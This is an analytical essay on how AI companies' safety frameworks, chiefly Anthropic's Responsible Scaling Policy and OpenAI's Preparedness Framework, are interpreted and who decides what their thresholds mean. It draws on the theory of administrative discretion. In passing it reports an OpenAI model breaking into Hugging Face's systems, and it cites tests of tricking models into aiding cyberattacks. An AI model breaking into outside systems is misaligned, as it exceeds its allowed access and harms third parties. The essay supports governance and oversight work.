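# Who decides what an AI company's safety framework means

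## Lab safety frameworks and the study of frontline discretion

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out which model capabilities it would consider dangerous, how it tests for them, and what safeguards it will apply when it finds them. Frameworks cover severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The first framework appeared in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to the research organisation METR in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The twelve include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

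A safety framework describes dangerous capabilities in words, which people then have to apply to particular models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, contains a threshold (a described level of capability that triggers further safeguards) for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in a science or engineering subject as an example of such a background. Suppose that in a trial, science graduates with access to a model get further through a laboratory procedure than graduates who have only a search engine, but most people in both groups still fail. The policy contains no pass mark, so somebody at the company has to decide whether the model significantly helped.

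### From a threat to a release decision

Biological weapons are a good example of how the parts of a framework fit together, because eleven of the twelve frameworks METR compared cover them.

The company begins with a threat model, an account of how its AI could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe. Here, a person with bad intentions and modest training might use a chatbot to make up for missing expertise. The company then derives its thresholds from the threat model. OpenAI has two for each type of danger, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. It reaches Critical if, among other things, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

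Staff then test the model. Some tests compare the model's answers to written questions with those of experts. Others, called uplift trials, compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Testers also have to try hard to draw out everything the model can do, or they will understate the danger.

The company uses the results to make a determination, its official finding on whether the model meets the threshold. This step is harder than the companies foresaw. Anthropic (2026), explaining a rewrite of its policy, reported that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. The company supported an extensive trial in a physical laboratory to assess the risk. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so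 long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. Such precautionary designations, in which a company treats a model as if it had met the threshold because it cannot rule that out, have become common. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with added safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. This caution protects the public without settling whether a model has met the threshold. But Anthropic acknowledges that a company has a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act when it is unsure whether its own model is dangerous.

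For its threshold on known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic relies on classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content), access controls, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the protections, and security against theft of the model. Someone also has to judge whether these safeguards are enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches High until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", so before deployment somebody must decide that the residual risk, which is the risk left after the safeguards, is small enough.

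Senior executives, advised by their staff, make the final decision to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks state conditions for halting deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development. Those conditions depend on the earlier findings, so a company that interprets "significantly" or "sufficiently" in its own favor may never meet them.

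### From voluntary policy to legal document

METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published its first version on 19 September of that year. Anthropic built it on if-then commitments, under which it would introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a given level of capability. The company also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as the research institute GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI's first framework followed on 18 December 2023, according to the policy database AGORA. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more have since joined them.

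Legislators then took up the idea. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passages that METR reproduces, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and to describe the thresholds they use. Developers still set those thresholds themselves. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act commits its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, and New York has passed a law similar to California's.

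As a result, the largest companies now keep more than one document. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to show how its practices match the Californian and European requirements. Its older Preparedness Framework remains in force as the basis of the company's own approach, and OpenAI warns that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic likewise uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in its main policy and addresses the statutory definitions elsewhere. A finding under one document therefore may not hold under the other.

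At least one voluntary safety framework became looser while the law was tightening. In February 2026, Anthropic separated the measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone. The company reasoned that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Bengio and colleagues observe that most risk management in the field is still voluntary.

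### Discretion in public agencies

Scholars of government have long studied the gap between general rules and particular cases. The American legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, in *Discretionary Justice* (1969), held that an official has discretion wherever the effective limits on their power leave them "free to make a choice among possible courses of action or inaction". Effective limits are those that actually hold an official back, and these may be weaker than the rulebook suggests. The definition also covers inaction, so a police officer who lets a driver go has used discretion, just like one who writes a ticket.

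Davis wanted to abolish discretion that served no purpose. He wanted rules to confine the rest, openness to structure it, and supervision and review to check it. He sought the best degree of control for each power, which he did not think was the greatest possible degree. Still, he liked detail, and he admired the federal tax regulations, which then filled more than four thousand double-column pages.

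Reviewing the book in the *Michigan Law Review*, the sociologist Albert Reiss (1970) complained that Davis never explained how to find the best degree of control and offered no before-and-after evidence that his remedies reduced injustice. Reiss also suspected that rules create discretion as well as limit it, because an official with many rules can choose among them. He guessed that openness was the most important of Davis's three remedies and perhaps the easiest to subvert, as when a court moves its real business from the courtroom to the judge's chambers. He also thought Davis had overlooked professionals, whose core work is judging individual cases and who ordinarily answer for those judgments only to their peers.

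That last objection bears directly on AI companies, whose testers are specialists in a young field. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and began to require an argued case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. In Davis's terms, the company widened its own discretion. It may have been right to, since a fixed list of outdated tests would have confined the testers without making anyone safer. But the change made openness and review more important.

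Davis looked at discretion chiefly as a source of injustice to individuals. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) examined its effect on policy. He studied public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, such as teachers, police officers, social workers and lower-court judges. Lipsky argued that their individual decisions "add up to" the policy of the agency. Legislators and senior officials set the broad outlines, such as levels of benefit and categories of eligibility, but what citizens receive depends on the routines and shortcuts of the people who handle their cases.

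One of Lipsky's examples concerns how doctors interpreted a single category. Hospitals of the US Veterans Administration could treat outpatients only if they needed tests or other care before an expected admission. Doctors disliked the restriction, and remarkably few of the patients they listed under the exception were ever admitted. Then the agency began to permit outpatient care openly. At one hospital, the new programme took in 148 patients in its first five months, while the number listed as awaiting admission fell from 122 to 73, and 51 patients moved straight from the old list to the new programme. Lipsky inferred that the doctors had been treating outpatients all along by pretending that they would later admit them. The written rule had stayed the same during that time, but the doctors' generous reading of "expected" had been the policy in practice.

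More rules would not necessarily have stopped frontline staff from using discretion. Lipsky found that welfare departments had so many rules, revised so often, that staff could enforce them only selectively, whereas Davis saw thousands of pages of regulations as an achievement. Lipsky also doubted that anyone could write instructions for work that depends on observing and judging a complicated situation.

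Lipsky traced the behaviour of these workers to the conditions of their jobs. Resources are chronically short, and demand rises to meet whatever the agency supplies. Staff have vague or conflicting goals, and progress towards them is difficult or impossible to measure. Clients, most of whom have no choice about being there, have little influence on how the work is judged. Lipsky noted that his analysis depends on these conditions. Legal aid lawyers who took four or five cases at a time would behave differently from those with a crushing caseload. The staff who test AI models rarely face members of the public, so the theory applies to them only to the extent that they share the other pressures, such as lack of time, unclear goals and results that are hard to measure.

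### What counts as accountability

If discretion is unavoidable, much depends on whether the people who use it must answer for it. "Accountability" is a loose word, but Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines it more precisely in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organisation whose conduct is at issue, and the forum is whoever receives the explanation, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office.

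The actor first reports and justifies its conduct to the forum, which it is under some obligation to do. The forum can then question whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate. Finally, the forum can pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences because without it, he argues, the actor is merely providing information. The consequences need not be formal, since public embarrassment can be enough, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, may expose a failing and leave it to parliament to act.

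The definition excludes transparency and consultation, which often pass for accountability. Publishing a document does not guarantee that any particular body will scrutinise it, and consultation takes place before a decision, whereas an actor gives account afterwards. A system card, for example, is the document that a company publishes with a new model to report its tests and safeguards. It gives the public information and often a justification, but no reader has a right to an answer from the company. A company board meets every part of the definition if it can question the chief executive about the same release and dismiss the chief executive if the answers are poor.

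Voluntary promises are harder to classify. Bovens accepts that an obligation to explain can be informal or even self-imposed, as with voluntary audits, but he insists that the actor must feel obliged to come forward and must not be free to give any account it likes. A framework that a company wrote for itself, and can rewrite, may or may not meet these conditions.

### One organisation in every role

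In the textbook account of government, a legislature writes the rule, an agency applies it, a court settles what it means and an auditor reports on the agency's compliance. These roles overlap more in practice, and Davis himself praised agencies for making their own rules. Still, a veteran or welfare claimant who disputes an official's reading of a rule can usually take the dispute to someone outside that official's office.

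The company that writes a safety framework also interprets it, applies it to its own product and reports on its own compliance. At Anthropic, one officer's duties include proposing changes to the policy, approving releases under it and making "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The company can also resolve a doubt about what the policy means by changing the text, with its board's approval. It did so in July 2026, when internal discussion turned up a case that its threshold for automated AI research had not clearly covered.

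There are good reasons to keep these tasks together. The people who understand the tests mostly work at the company, much of the evidence is too sensitive to circulate, and outside rule-makers could not keep up with the science. But the company also has a product whose release depends on the answer. Anthropic concedes that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate, but under its current policy its own executives make that decision.

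## What the wording of a threshold leaves open

The less a framework settles in advance, the more those executives decide. A better definition would close the gaps that come from an unclear word. It would help less where the text doesn't say how sure the company must be, what triggers a duty, or how much risk is tolerable.

### Meaning, proof, triggers and sufficiency

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers models that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws without human help "in many hardened real-world critical systems". Hardened systems have extra protection against attack. OpenAI gives no number for "many". It placed a model called Astra at this level in September 2026. As evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites benchmark scores and expert-led tests in which the model broke through the defences of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating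 system. A stricter reader could have asked for more systems, or for something more obviously critical than a browser. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which called for stronger safeguards, but a company that preferred to wait could have used the same wording to justify waiting.

People who agree on what "many" means can still disagree about how strong the evidence must be. Suppose testers put the chance that a model has a dangerous capability at 30 per cent. A company that must rule the capability out has to add safeguards, but one that must act only on a demonstrated danger does not. Anthropic recommends that, as sabotage by AI systems becomes harder to rule out, developers produce assessments "demonstrating that AI models lack the ability" to carry it out irreversibly. That puts the burden of proof on whoever argues that the model is safe. OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment" of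 all the evidence and sets no standard of proof, and in practice it has applied more than one. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and the company tightened security on that basis. Less than four weeks later, it said it believed Astra had reached Critical.

Anthropic also seems to have applied different standards to neighbouring thresholds. It treated its Mythos 5 model as having reached the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

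The wording can also leave unclear whether a duty depends on one condition or a combination. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) for large-scale internal use of a model that reaches High in cybersecurity. Next to that requirement, it describes one of the dangers as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. One reader will conclude that every model at High needs the safeguards, and another that only those with long-range autonomy do. This disagreement became public in 2026. Further testing could not settle it, because the two readers may agree about everything the model can do.

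OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk before release requires someone to decide how much is enough. Staff choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews the evidence, then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, partly by considering the risk from other developers' models. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into assisting cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was satisfied with this result, given its other layers of protection. Its framework contains no figure that an outsider could compare with the result, and better measurement would not supply one, because somebody would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

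OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for what sufficiently minimising risk means in practice. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards did not state any level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules, which settle in advance what counts as a breach, and standards, which state an aim and leave someone to decide afterwards whether it was met. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard.

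Rules are hard to write well because the drafter has to foresee the cases. They also fit some cases badly. A speed limit of 50 may be too low for an empty road and too high for an icy one, and a driver who cares only about the rule will drive at exactly 50 on both. Standards are easy to write but hard to apply, since someone has to gather the facts and argue each case, and drivers cannot be certain beforehand what a judge will think. Courts reduce that uncertainty over time by publishing their reasons and following earlier decisions, which gradually makes the meaning of "reasonable" more specific. A company's past determinations could clarify "sufficiently" in the same way if the company published its full reasons and felt bound by them.

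Anthropic has tried both precise rules and general requirements. The rules in its first policy included a three-month interval between rounds of testing and a sixfold margin of further scaling between a model and the next threshold. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round of testing three days late. It also reported that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, because its techniques could not predict that far ahead with confidence. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal and said the extra three days had produced better tests. It then lengthened the interval to six months and replaced the margin with a general requirement to estimate how capabilities would grow.

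Both rules were arguably bad. Anthropic found that the short interval had pushed its teams to test often when they could have been improving their methods. But the company could state precisely how it had fallen short, and it is hard to imagine anyone identifying a three-day shortfall if the standard had been "sufficiently".

Many thresholds mix the two forms. OpenAI places a model at Critical for self-improvement if, for example, it causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". Someone has to decide what counts as a generation and how many months are "several", even though the fraction looks like a rule.

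### Doubling progress or doubling productivity

Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic made its thresholds more detailed while it loosened its rules on testing. A model now meets the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate and it is plausible that automation is substantially responsible.

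Anthropic explains "double" with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective. Together these give a ninefold "effective scale-up". Doubling the rate means fitting two such years of progress into one. Because growth multiplies, that is an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9), though a casual reader might expect 18-fold.

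An earlier version of the threshold referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic said that it meant only the first, and its policy now states that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

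The two readings soon give different results. Suppose AI doubles every researcher's productivity while purchases of computing power grow as before. If algorithms then improve at twice their usual rate, they become nine times as effective in a year instead of three times. Combined with the growth in computing power, that gives only a 27-fold scale-up. Even this assumes too much, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so some of their additional ideas will have to wait. If the rate of algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of productivity, the scale-up is about 14-fold.

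| Illustrative year | Computing power | Algorithms | Effective scale-up | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Productivity doubles, with square-root returns | 3× | 4.7× | 14× | 1.2 |
| Productivity doubles, with full returns | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Anthropic's threshold | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |

In both middle rows, the model meets the threshold under the rejected reading but not under the adopted one. With square-root returns and no additional computing power, researchers would have to become nine times as productive to reach 81.

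The evidence from 2026 falls into this gap. In March, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic employees was that the company's Mythos Preview model had quadrupled their output, The Decoder reported, although Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic also measured an eightfold rise in the code its engineers produced. Its *When AI builds itself* calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa, a researcher at METR, put the eightfold figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that researchers' total output had more than doubled (Kwa 2026). Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some colleagues at METR disagreed with the conclusion.

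There are reasons to be wary of such numbers. People surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work, but METR's own staff, who knew of earlier research in which people overestimated such gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised a more basic problem, that Anthropic had not made clear what it meant by "productivity uplift".

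Still, Anthropic would have struggled to deny that its models had met the threshold on the rejected reading, though it concluded that they had not on the adopted one. In August, according to a report carried by Webull, an investment platform, the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast. It also lowered its confidence in that assessment because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements. The two findings are consistent because, with square-root returns, even a genuine fourfold gain in productivity produces only the 27-fold year.

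Anthropic's reading makes sense because the danger comes from how fast capabilities grow, not from how productive researchers are. It is also the reading under which the company has not crossed its own threshold. The evidence this reading relies on may arrive late, because productivity can rise well before capabilities visibly grow faster.

The number 81 also leaves open what to compare progress with. If progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI, and AI kept it at ninefold, then AI would have doubled the pace by fitting two years of progress into one, but the observed rate would not have changed. Anthropic decided in July 2026 that such a case does not count. Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it observed over an extended period before AI contributed much.

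### From wording to conduct

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined how far OpenAI's text binds the company. Their method comes from affordance theory, which studies how objects make particular actions easier or harder for particular people. For instance, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate refuses entry. They graded passages of the April 2025 framework this way. "Demand" and "refuse" are the strongest grades, because nobody can work around them. "Request", "encourage" and "discourage" are weaker, and "allow" is neutral. The researchers applied the grades to OpenAI's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group and the board committee that oversees safety, and compared the risks OpenAI had chosen to evaluate with a catalogue of 24 categories of AI risk.

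"The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices" found that the framework gave priority to evaluating risks in only three of the 24 categories, and even there requested evaluation rather than requiring it. The paper concluded that the framework encouraged OpenAI to deploy models with a "Medium" capability for severe harm and allowed the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones.

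They find no demands largely because they treat the framework as "materially nothing more than a PDF file". On that premise no wording could have earned the top grade, including the instruction to "halt further development" of a model at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Yet they grade the sentence that denies the Safety Advisory Group the power to block decisions as a "refuse", and it is hard to see how a PDF could refuse something if it cannot demand anything. Their finding about "Medium" is also a stretch. It rests on a note in which OpenAI dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because they had played no part in its operations, and dropping a label seems closer to allowing deployment than to encouraging it.

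They are right on the narrower point that the text alone doesn't guarantee OpenAI will take a given precaution, but it doesn't rule that out either. In August 2026 the company did more than one would expect if the text were only a list of requests. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning, a major stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It was also holding back its largest planned run. It then had only preliminary evidence that Astra might be at Critical.

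It is unclear how much of this restraint came from the framework. The pause followed an incident in which another OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI gave both events as reasons for slowing down. It also continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first announcing its concern. Whether this satisfied the instruction to halt development is a matter of interpretation. By then the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

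The legal setting also matters, but Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study it systematically. Under a law like California's, a sentence in a safety framework can bind a company if a regulator can enforce it.

### The price of flexibility

The best argument for open wording is that nobody can foresee what the evidence will look like. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A stronger model could not have scored higher, and OpenAI also suspected that Astra might have seen some of the test material in training. If the company had written an ExploitBench score into its threshold in 2025, that score would have been of little use by the time the company needed it.

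OpenAI therefore built a replacement from 20 more recent flaws. While taking that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. A checklist that counted only solved problems would not have recorded this result, although finding unknown flaws is a large part of what the Critical threshold covers. Anthropic similarly found that a fixed list of safeguards for future models is "overly rigid".

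This flexibility leaves outsiders unable to predict what the company will do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz called Anthropic's rewritten policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and advised readers to plan accordingly.

Outsiders also struggle to check a decision once the company has made it. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the company's periodic published assessment of its models' risks. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer, and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the published evidence alone. In an updated review, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but still thought the report didn't contain enough evidence to show this. A reader who knew less than METR would have had to either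 trust Anthropic or reject a conclusion that was probably right.

A company can keep a standard and still make a commitment that outsiders can check. OpenAI already sets "indicative thresholds", scores fixed before testing that suggest a model may have crossed the threshold, and it leaves the Safety Advisory Group free to weigh other evidence. It does not promise to publish those scores in advance. If it did, the group could still depart from them, but outsiders would know when it had.

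## Whom the frameworks name as the decider

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive picks settles the questions that the safety framework's wording leaves open. At Anthropic, the chief executive settles them together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The two companies differ more over who can stop these people, who appoints their advisers and who can rewrite the text.

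### Two approvals at Anthropic

Anthropic's current framework is version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. It was still listed as the latest version when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

Anthropic makes its main decisions through the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Subject experts on its staff assess the risks and write the draft. The company then asks other employees to look for weak methods and missing evidence, and it usually also consults outsiders it trusts. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft and the comments, then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models.

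The executives ordinarily make the decision before they send it, along with the report and the staff's internal comments, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The directors and trustees can still question the decision, and they can see in the comments any objections that the executives rejected.

The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. The report needs approval from both, so presumably either can block it. The strength of the officer's veto depends on who can replace the officer, which the policy also doesn't cover. It describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff".

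GovAI notes that Anthropic has promised to have such an officer since its first policy in 2023. Sam McCandlish, who held the role first, and Jared Kaplan, who took over in October 2024, are both co-founders. A co-founder can probably resist a chief executive more easily than an ordinary employee could, but also has more to gain from the company's success.

The officer interprets the policy, approves releases, checks major contracts against the policy, and oversees whether the work has enough resources. Risk Reports do not come out with every new model, so the officer's approval matters most for releases between reports. The list of duties gives that approval to the officer without mentioning the chief executive.

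Anthropic names no other interpreter and provides no appeal from the officer's reading. The board controls the text, since it must approve any change after consulting the Trust, but the chief executive and the officer propose the changes. A director who thought the officer was reading a threshold too generously would find no procedure in the policy for correcting that reading. The director would have to persuade one of the two executives to propose clearer text, or use the board's general authority over management.

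### When the board and the Trust must agree

In one case, the two executives cannot approve a Risk Report by themselves. The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve it if an argument about marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to proceed. Marginal risk is the risk that a company's model adds to what other developers' models already pose. The argument is that the industry's models together pose a high risk, but that stopping would achieve little because rivals would carry on.

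An extra check makes sense here because any developer could point to its rivals to justify almost any release. But the directors and trustees have to agree only when the executives admit that the danger is serious. If the executives conclude, even wrongly, that their safeguards have made the risk low, they need nobody else's approval.

The policy does not specify who decides whether the argument about rivals played a major or minor role, so the decision presumably falls under the officer's general power of interpretation. The requirement applies to Risk Reports, so it is unclear what would happen if Anthropic used the same argument to release a model two months before the next report was due.

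Anthropic must obtain outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the published version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each find that too much was left out, so none of them can block that finding alone. A model counts as highly capable if the company concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, but the policy does not specify who reaches that conclusion.

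That gap began to matter in November 2026, when Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build, a day after concluding in a system card that its newest model had not (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Both statements can be true. But the policy defines "highly capable" as a property of a model, so a finding about the company's overall progress does not clearly trigger the duty to get a review.

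Since version 3.2 of Anthropic's framework, in April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an external review of any Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. The executives have no stated right to refuse such a request, although the review may be private.

A reviewer's disagreement can embarrass Anthropic, but nothing in the policy obliges the company to change its determination. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR agreed that catastrophic risks had been low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

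### Who controls Anthropic's board

The Trust's greater power is over the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, explains that the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The Trust also chooses its own members, and Anthropic announced that the Trust recently appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Anthropic describes the Trust's role beyond selecting directors as advising the board and the company's leaders.

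Directors of a Delaware corporation have general authority over its management, so the board could presumably order the executives to reverse a decision even though the safety policy has no procedure for it. If the board refused, the Trust could replace most of its members. That is a powerful threat against executives who repeatedly misread the policy, but a slow and clumsy way to correct one release decision, especially if the trustees hear about the decision only after it is made.

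Under the structure in the Anthropic filing, a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Other employees receive a different class of shares, which carry votes only on limited matters.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust's independence has a limit that the safety policy does not mention. The chief executive, whose decisions the Trust is supposed to watch, is one of the founders and could help override it with enough support from colleagues and staff. Mowshowitz also judged that the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The distinction matters because challenging a reading of a biology threshold takes technical help,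 not just the general good judgment needed to replace a director.

### One decision-maker at OpenAI

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Staff compile a Capabilities Report with the test results and, where needed, a Safeguards Report with the planned protections and an estimate of the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both. It can find that a model has crossed a threshold, ask for deeper tests or conclude that the safeguards are inadequate. It also approves the threat models that the thresholds are based on.

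OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group sends all of its recommendations to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership makes every final decision, including whether to accept the residual risk. It can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot, in OpenAI's word, "filibuster".

That explanation is partly convincing. A committee that could delay a release indefinitely would have a veto without having to take responsibility for using it. With one decision-maker, everyone knows who is answerable. But leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and decides whether to reappoint members when their one-year terms end. A member who wants to stay has a reason to avoid recommendations the chief executive will dislike. Under the framework, the group is also meant to keep further demands "as targeted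 and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks, which adds to the pressure.

The chair makes any final decision the group needs. The framework does not mention voting, so if members disagree, the recommendation to the chief executive may be the judgment of one person the chief executive selected.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has no officer with a general power to interpret its framework. Its Safety Advisory Group makes the "final determination" when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. On other points, the group reviews the evidence and oversees adherence, and leadership then decides. Leadership may be able to decide coverage too, because the clause that lets it act without the group makes no exception for coverage.

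The chief executive can also approve changes to the rules. The group reviews a proposed amendment and makes a recommendation, which goes through the same process as any other. No clause requires the board's approval for an amendment, or for relaxing OpenAI's safeguards because another developer has released a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI must first assess that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change publicly, and it must stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI's leadership decides whether it has met these conditions.

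### OpenAI's board and its safety committee

The board's power to intervene is more explicit at OpenAI than at Anthropic. The listed powers of the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee are to review leadership's decisions and require reports. The board itself may reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary".

Published accounts disagree on whether OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sits on its Safety and Security Committee, probably because the membership changed. Altman was a member when OpenAI created the committee in May 2024. He left that September, when the company made it independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. His departure removed a conflict of interest, since he would otherwise have been reviewing his own decisions.

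OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework leaves this arrangement in place. Its passage on accepting risk sets conditions under which a model "may be approved" but doesn't name who approves it. The framework refers readers to the older Preparedness Framework for details of deployment decisions. OpenAI describes the committee in that older framework as part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business.

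The newer document also gives other people a role. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to it and decides which are required. The Safety Advisory Group may propose changes, and so may several executives, including the general counsel and the heads of safety systems and preparedness. OpenAI presents material changes to the safety committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which is weaker than asking for their approval. The Irish board also oversees systemic risk for the purposes of European rules.

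These differences could matter because the two documents share some wording. The newer framework's top tier for cyberattacks repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word, including the undefined "many". If the lawyers wanted to clarify "many" in one document, they would follow a different process from the one the Safety Advisory Group would use in the other. OpenAI provides no rule for which reading should prevail if the two differ.

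The OpenAI rights in the table below come from the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which the company began rewriting in 2026.

| Question | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, April 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts the assessment? | Subject experts on the staff | Staff |
| Who recommends? | No formal body, though staff and some outsiders comment | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate |
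| Who else must approve? | Board and Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | Nobody |
| Who can reverse the decision? | Not stated | Board |
| Who appoints the officer or advisers? | Not stated | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Who interprets the text? | Responsible Scaling Officer | The group, on whether a model is covered; otherwise not stated |
| Who approves changes to it? | Board, after consulting the Trust | Chief executive or a delegate |

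Neither arrangement is clearly stricter overall. Anthropic needs more people to agree before it acts, and its chief executive cannot loosen the policy alone. OpenAI's chief executive can act alone, but the board has a stated right to reverse the decision. A cautious director would probably prefer Anthropic's rule on amendments and OpenAI's rule on reversals, and a company could adopt both.

### The other developers

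Other companies' frameworks also leave decisions to senior management, though some give more detail than others. Under Microsoft's framework of February 2025, one of the clearer ones, staff send the executives responsible for AI governance a recommendation and an assessment of the model before and after safeguards. Those executives or their delegates then decide. Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to the framework.

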